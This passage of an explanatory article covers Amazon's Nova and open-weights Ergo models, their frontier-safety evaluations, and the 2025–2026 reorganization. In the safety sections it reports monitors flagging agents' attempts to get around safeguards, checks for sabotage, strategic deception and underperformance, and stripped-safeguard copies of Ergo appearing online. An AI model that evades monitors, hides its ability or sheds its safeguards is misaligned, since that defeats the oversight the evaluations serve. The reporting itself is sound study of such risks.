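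In the next, much larger test, Nemesys evaluated Nova 2 Lite with nearly 800 participants and again placed the model below the overall threshold. But Nemesys found "a meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model improved the technical side of participants' plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. Krishna and colleagues did not publish the size of the uplift, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to the threshold or whether the new filters were enough.

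### Testing for hacking and automated research

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden string. Premier and Pro each solved one without guidance, and Nova 2 Lite solved four. But Amazon had told Stanford's researchers that Premier scored about 80% on a proprietary set of such challenges. The two sets may differ greatly in difficulty, but Amazon did not explain the gap.

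Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware and find unknown flaws in software. They judged Premier below the threshold but published no scores. Testers tried Nova 2 Lite on simulated company networks and found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security.

A more basic problem with the Premier tests is that they may not have found the limits of the model's ability, which is the purpose of a maximal capability evaluation. Krishna and colleagues attributed several of the model's failures to its filters or safety training rather than to a lack of technical knowledge. If they were right, a user who got around the safeguards might do better than the testers did.

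Amazon tested Nova's ability to automate research with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that an AI agent attempts alone with limited computing power. Premier could plan and debug, but in one task it submitted a repaired model that would not run. METR reviewed the records of six tasks and found every solution either broken or clearly worse than the reference. Nova 2 Lite also made basic mistakes. When asked to design and train a small language model, it kept changing the design and overlooked the training. Amazon's conclusion about automated research is the best supported of its three, because both models were so far from replacing a researcher.

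Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of a model worked together or competed on a complex goal, while other models monitored them for unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards. The monitors flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Pro's. The team attributed the higher rate to Premier's more complex behaviour and said that no case crossed a threshold. METR found no signs of sabotage or strategic deception, but it recommended repeating some of the simulations without Amazon's filters, which had been on, in case the model was performing below its real ability.

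METR had a narrower role in evaluating Nova 2 Lite than Amazon's phrase "independent auditors" might suggest. METR agreed that the model was below the research threshold, but it relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave it information to help rule out the possibility that the tests had badly understated the model's ability. Amazon promised safety reports for the other Nova 2 models as each became generally available, so reports for Pro and Omni, which were still in preview, were not yet due.

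### Stanford's transparency score

The broadest outside assessment, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measured disclosure rather than safety. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Amazon got 39 for Premier, which was below the average of 40.69 but still in the top half, because a few high scores, led by IBM's 95, raised the average.

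Amazon had scored 12 in 2023, when its entry was Titan Text, which Fortune (2023) noted was still in private preview. Its score rose to 41 in 2024. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged for 2025, so the two-point fall that year means little.

Amazon did fairly well on safety policy, earning points for publishing its risk thresholds, naming its outside evaluators and listing the safeguards meant for each risk. It did worse on evidence, publishing no figures for fairness, robustness or privacy, although it listed all three as risks it had considered. Unlike Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, it did not show how much its safeguards reduced harmful answers. It also did not disclose its outside evaluators' terms, such as who controlled publication of their findings.

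The researchers let companies respond before the scores became final. Amazon replied with the Premier results on weapons, hacking and automated research, and said that it paid its outside evaluators. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon no point for either answer, because the results covered only two of its five risk categories and Amazon had not given the terms of the outside evaluations. Companies could earn some points for disclosure alone. Amazon earned one for stating that it gave no researchers special access to Nova, a policy that makes outside testing harder.

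Prasad had told TIME that he wanted "sustainable" AI, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists Amazon among the ten of 13 companies that disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use involved in building their models. None of the 13 reported how much their training data overlapped with the benchmarks they used. Amazon could have published that figure for Nova, which would have helped address Prasad's own complaint that benchmark questions leak into training data.

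## The December 2025 departure and what replaced the AGI organization

On December 17, 2025, two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Andy Jassy told Amazon's staff that Rohit Prasad "has decided to leave Amazon at the end of this year". The news came near the end of a long reorganization memo, which Amazon published the same day. Jassy put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new organization that would run the company's largest AI models, chip design and quantum computing research. DeSantis would report directly to Jassy, as Prasad had.

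DeSantis had worked at Amazon for 27 years, mostly on cloud infrastructure. He led EC2, the service that rents out computing power, when it launched in 2006. He also led the 2015 purchase of Annapurna Labs, whose engineers design Amazon's chips, and later ran the company's data centres. Jassy chose Pieter Abbeel, the Berkeley professor who had come to Amazon from Covariant, to lead the "frontier model research team", which builds the general base model that other teams adapt. Abbeel would also keep working with Amazon's robotics group.

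The AGI organization, including its work on Alexa's AI, became one part of DeSantis's group, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025).

### The case for joining models and chips

Jassy's stated reason was "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". He did not list the advantages, but the general argument is that a company can design its models and chips to suit each other. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the parameters the model is using from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Engineers who control both the model and the chip can design a model that uses fewer parameters at a time, store those parameters in a format the chip processes quickly, and build the next chip with memory that suits the model. A company that rents its chips from Nvidia can do only the first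 two.

Jassy also said that Amazon often starts a business wherever the first customer need appears and later decides where it fits best. He had taken the largest models out of the division that made Alexa in 2023 and was now grouping them with the hardware.

The new organization did not cover everything in Jassy's argument, though. GeekWire reported a separate memo in which Matt Garman, the head of AWS, divided the cloud business into seven groups. AWS kept the data centres, the AI services and a group working on AI agents. DeSantis could make trade-offs between a model and a chip on his own authority, but he had to work with Garman's managers on the cloud software and data centres.

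### Explanations of the departure

Jassy's reason explains why one executive should run both models and chips, but not why Prasad left. According to the memo, leaving was Prasad's decision, but it doesn't give his reason or state whether he decided before or after learning of the reorganization. If he had kept his job under the new structure, he would presumably have reported to DeSantis instead of the chief executive. That could have been reason enough to leave, but this is an inference from the organization chart.

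The press offered another explanation, that Amazon was trailing in AI. Goldman called the news "somewhat of a surprise", since Prasad had just been on stage at re:Invent, but recalled two years of reports that Amazon's Alexa and AGI work had struggled and fallen behind. She also cited the Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik, who had said in October that AWS was in "last place" in the AI cloud race. He was judging the whole cloud business, of which Nova was a small part. GeekWire wrote that people generally saw Amazon as a "fast follower" behind OpenAI and Google, but noted that the Nova models were competitive on benchmarks.

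Neither article reported that Jassy had pushed Prasad out. Jassy was plausibly dissatisfied, since the new Alexa came out well over a year late and Prasad's group had missed its 2024 target of overtaking Claude. But Nova 2 had just closed much of the gap with rivals, and an executive who wants to leave might well wait for a major launch. The evidence fits a forced exit, a voluntary one or something in between.

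Prasad gave no hint of leaving when GeekWire interviewed him at re:Invent. He called Nova Forge "a game changer" and said Amazon wanted to prove that AI could deliver real value to businesses. He complained that people in Silicon Valley described AGI as "some kind of a god power". His own aim was "generally intelligent systems that you can specialize for your purpose". That goal was more modest than the AI "capable of any tasks" he had described in 2023, and very close to a description of Forge.

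Amazon's dealings with other developers also weakened the case for a broad range of in-house models. Goldman noted that in the week of the memo, The Information and Bloomberg reported that Amazon was discussing a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic had already agreed to train on them. One of the original arguments for Nova was that it would use Amazon's chips, and outside customers could now do that on a much larger scale.

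### The cuts of 2026

David Luan, who ran the AGI Lab in San Francisco, left in February 2026. In July Amazon laid off staff and closed the lab, which it had announced about 19 months earlier. Of the three researchers most prominent in Amazon's AGI work at the end of 2024, only Abbeel was still leading any of it.

At the end of July, Business Insider reported that Amazon was also winding down most of the Nova line (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Premier, Omni, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel would remain available to existing customers, but Amazon would no longer prioritize developing them. Some staff called this "KTLO" mode, for "keep the lights on". Other Nova products continued.

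The choice of products reversed part of Prasad's strategy. In 2024 he had cited video generation as a reason for Amazon to build its own models, but Amazon was now giving up further work on Reel, its video generation model. It was also giving up further work on Omni, the closest it had come to a single model for every medium, and on Premier, the top model in the original range.

Amazon moved the resources to Frontier Model Research (FMR), under Abbeel, which was to produce a single flagship model in time for re:Invent. Constantin called FMR a new effort and the whole change a "retreat". But Jassy's memo had already given Abbeel a frontier model research team inside the AGI organization, and Amazon seems to have kept that team, enlarged its role and cut much of what surrounded it. The report that a new flagship was coming proved correct four months later.

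In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), the commentator Florian Brand, speaking with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, said of this period that "everyone thought Nova is dead". Brand also said that Amazon had "axed their whole Amazon AGI team", but this was exaggerated, since the people who built the base model were still at work.

### Ergo

Amazon released the new model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. It is an open-weights model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, modify them and run them on their own machines. Amazon had not released the weights of its Nova models. Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weights models, but Ergo was the first that Amazon had built from scratch, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026).

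Ergo is a mixture of experts, a type of sparse model, with 1.1 trillion parameters. It uses only about 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. Reuters reported a larger figure for Olympus, 2 trillion parameters, but Ergo exists and outsiders can count its parameters.

Ergo has a narrower purpose than Nova. It reads and writes only text, so it cannot replace Canvas, Reel or Omni. Amazon designed it for programming and for agents that carry out long office tasks. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo accepts up to 1 million tokens and can write up to 128,000 in one response.

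*AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes DeSantis giving two reasons for releasing the weights. The first is that customers want control, including the freedom to run a model on their own hardware and train it on their own data. The second is that most of the strong open models come from a few companies based in China, which makes some customers worry about security, new regulations and continuity of supply. There is also a commercial reason, which DeSantis did not state. Many customers who like the idea of an open model will end up renting Ergo from AWS because it needs so much hardware. According to *Amazon Ergo* (KIberblick, 2026), the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's newest data-centre processors, depending on the type.

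The licence protects that business from large cloud competitors. Companies can use, change and sell Ergo without paying Amazon a fee, but a company that offers it to others as a hosted model needs a separate agreement if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months.

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At those prices, the earlier example of a million customer questions in a month would cost $3,500, compared with $1,850 for Nova 2 Lite and $240 for the first Nova Lite. So Ergo is a poor replacement for the cheap Nova models on simple, high-volume work. DeSantis's description of the price as "a fraction of the cost of models of similar capabilities" applies to harder tasks.

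Ergo's speed is the best evidence so far for Jassy's argument about joint design. On Amazon's Trainium3 chips, it writes more than 400 tokens a second. It reaches 2,200 tokens a second, according to AWS, on a new system called Trainium3SR, which uses Trainium3 to process the input and a second chip with very fast built-in memory to write the output. At the higher speed, a response of the maximum length would take about a minute instead of more than five. The faster mode was in limited preview at launch, and Amazon had not announced its price. Customers who run Ergo on other hardware may not get either speed.

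### How Ergo compares

Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo on 12 tests. It ran 10 of the tests itself and took the scores for the other two, AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA, from independent leaderboards. It also ran most of the tests on rival models. The table shows a selection of the scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weights rival. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed models.

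| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Who tested Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's held-out programming tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | Amazon |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's held-out long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | Amazon |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | Amazon |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | Amazon |
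| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | Amazon |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | Amazon |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | Independent leaderboard |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 87.5 | Amazon |

Amazon said, correctly, that Ergo came first or second among open-weights models on all seven of its programming tests, but three of its four first places came on Amazon's own private tests. On the nine public tests in the full set, Kimi led the open-weights models on eight and Ergo on one. Ergo came sixth of the eight open-weights models on GDPval-AA, though the scores were close.

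The private tests are still worth taking seriously because they use tasks from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design, and Amazon kept the test data out of Ergo's training. Prasad had asked for this kind of evaluation a year earlier. But Ergo may have an advantage, because Amazon chose the tasks and its researchers may have trained Ergo on similar Amazon work. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks to find out.

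The comparison with closed models makes the private tests more credible because it is much less favourable to Ergo. On the public DeepSWE, Ergo narrowly beat both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On AI SWE, it scored 20 points below Claude, and on the longest tasks it solved about a third as many. Amazon could have published only the DeepSWE results if it had wanted only a favourable comparison.

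DeSantis told the re:Invent audience that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, "but it's close". On the private tests, it was not very close. The results better support his claim that Ergo beats the best models of a few months earlier, since it scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on all three private tests and most of the public ones.

The economic case for Ergo depends on what a failed task costs. On AI SWE, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi took 21.7 minutes and $1.58. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), AWS said that Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and between $16 and $17 for Claude, but Ergo fails 35 tasks in 100 and Claude fails 15. If an engineer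 spends even half an hour finding and fixing each extra failure, the wages could easily exceed the saving.

Outside measurements put Ergo in roughly the same position among open models. Lambert said it scored about 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with the low 40s for Kimi and perhaps the low 30s for GLM 5.3, another Chinese model. He said it was the best an American open-weights model had looked in some time. Artificial Analysis had revised the index since Nova 2 Pro scored 62, so that score is not comparable with Ergo's.

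### Safety after an open release

Publishing the weights limits what Amazon can do about dangerous uses. Amazon could respond to Krishna and colleagues' radiological finding about Nova 2 Lite with stronger filters and monitoring because that model runs on Amazon's servers. Amazon cannot monitor a downloaded copy of Ergo, or withdraw it if a later test finds a problem. The Frontier Model Safety Framework also relies on protecting a dangerous model's weights from theft, which is pointless once they are public. Amazon therefore has to rely mainly on testing before release.

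In the framework, Amazon promises such testing for every frontier model, and it described Ergo as one in its announcement. The results for Nova 2 Lite are a poor substitute for tests of Ergo, because Nova 2 Lite was weak at hacking and machine-learning projects, whereas Amazon built Ergo to carry out long programming tasks on its own. Those skills are directly relevant to two of the framework's three thresholds, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

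The added danger is arguably small. The weapons and hacking thresholds depend on how much a model helps beyond existing tools, and anyone can already download Kimi, which beats Ergo on most public tests. On FrontierML, a test of machine-learning work, Ergo scored 24.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, so Ergo is unlikely to replace human researchers. But programming scores are weak evidence of ability in biology or chemistry, and how reassuring the comparison with Kimi is depends on how well Kimi has been tested.

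Ergo's licence leaves much of the responsibility with users. According to Millward, AWS says that customers who download or fine-tune the model must evaluate and safeguard their own deployments. Amazon requires human oversight and testing when Ergo contributes to decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. It also says it did not design or evaluate Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

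The licence forbids attacks on other people's systems and deliberate removal of the model's safeguards. KIberblick reported that by December 2, the day after the release, versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating on Hugging Face, where Amazon had posted the weights. Enforcing the licence will be hard because Amazon cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Less than three months before the release, Amazon had publicly called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards for AI, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

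### Prasad at Boston Dynamics

Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot and the humanoid Atlas, appointed Prasad chief executive on October 7, 2026, before Ergo came out. Abbeel had moved from a robotics startup to the team that built Ergo.
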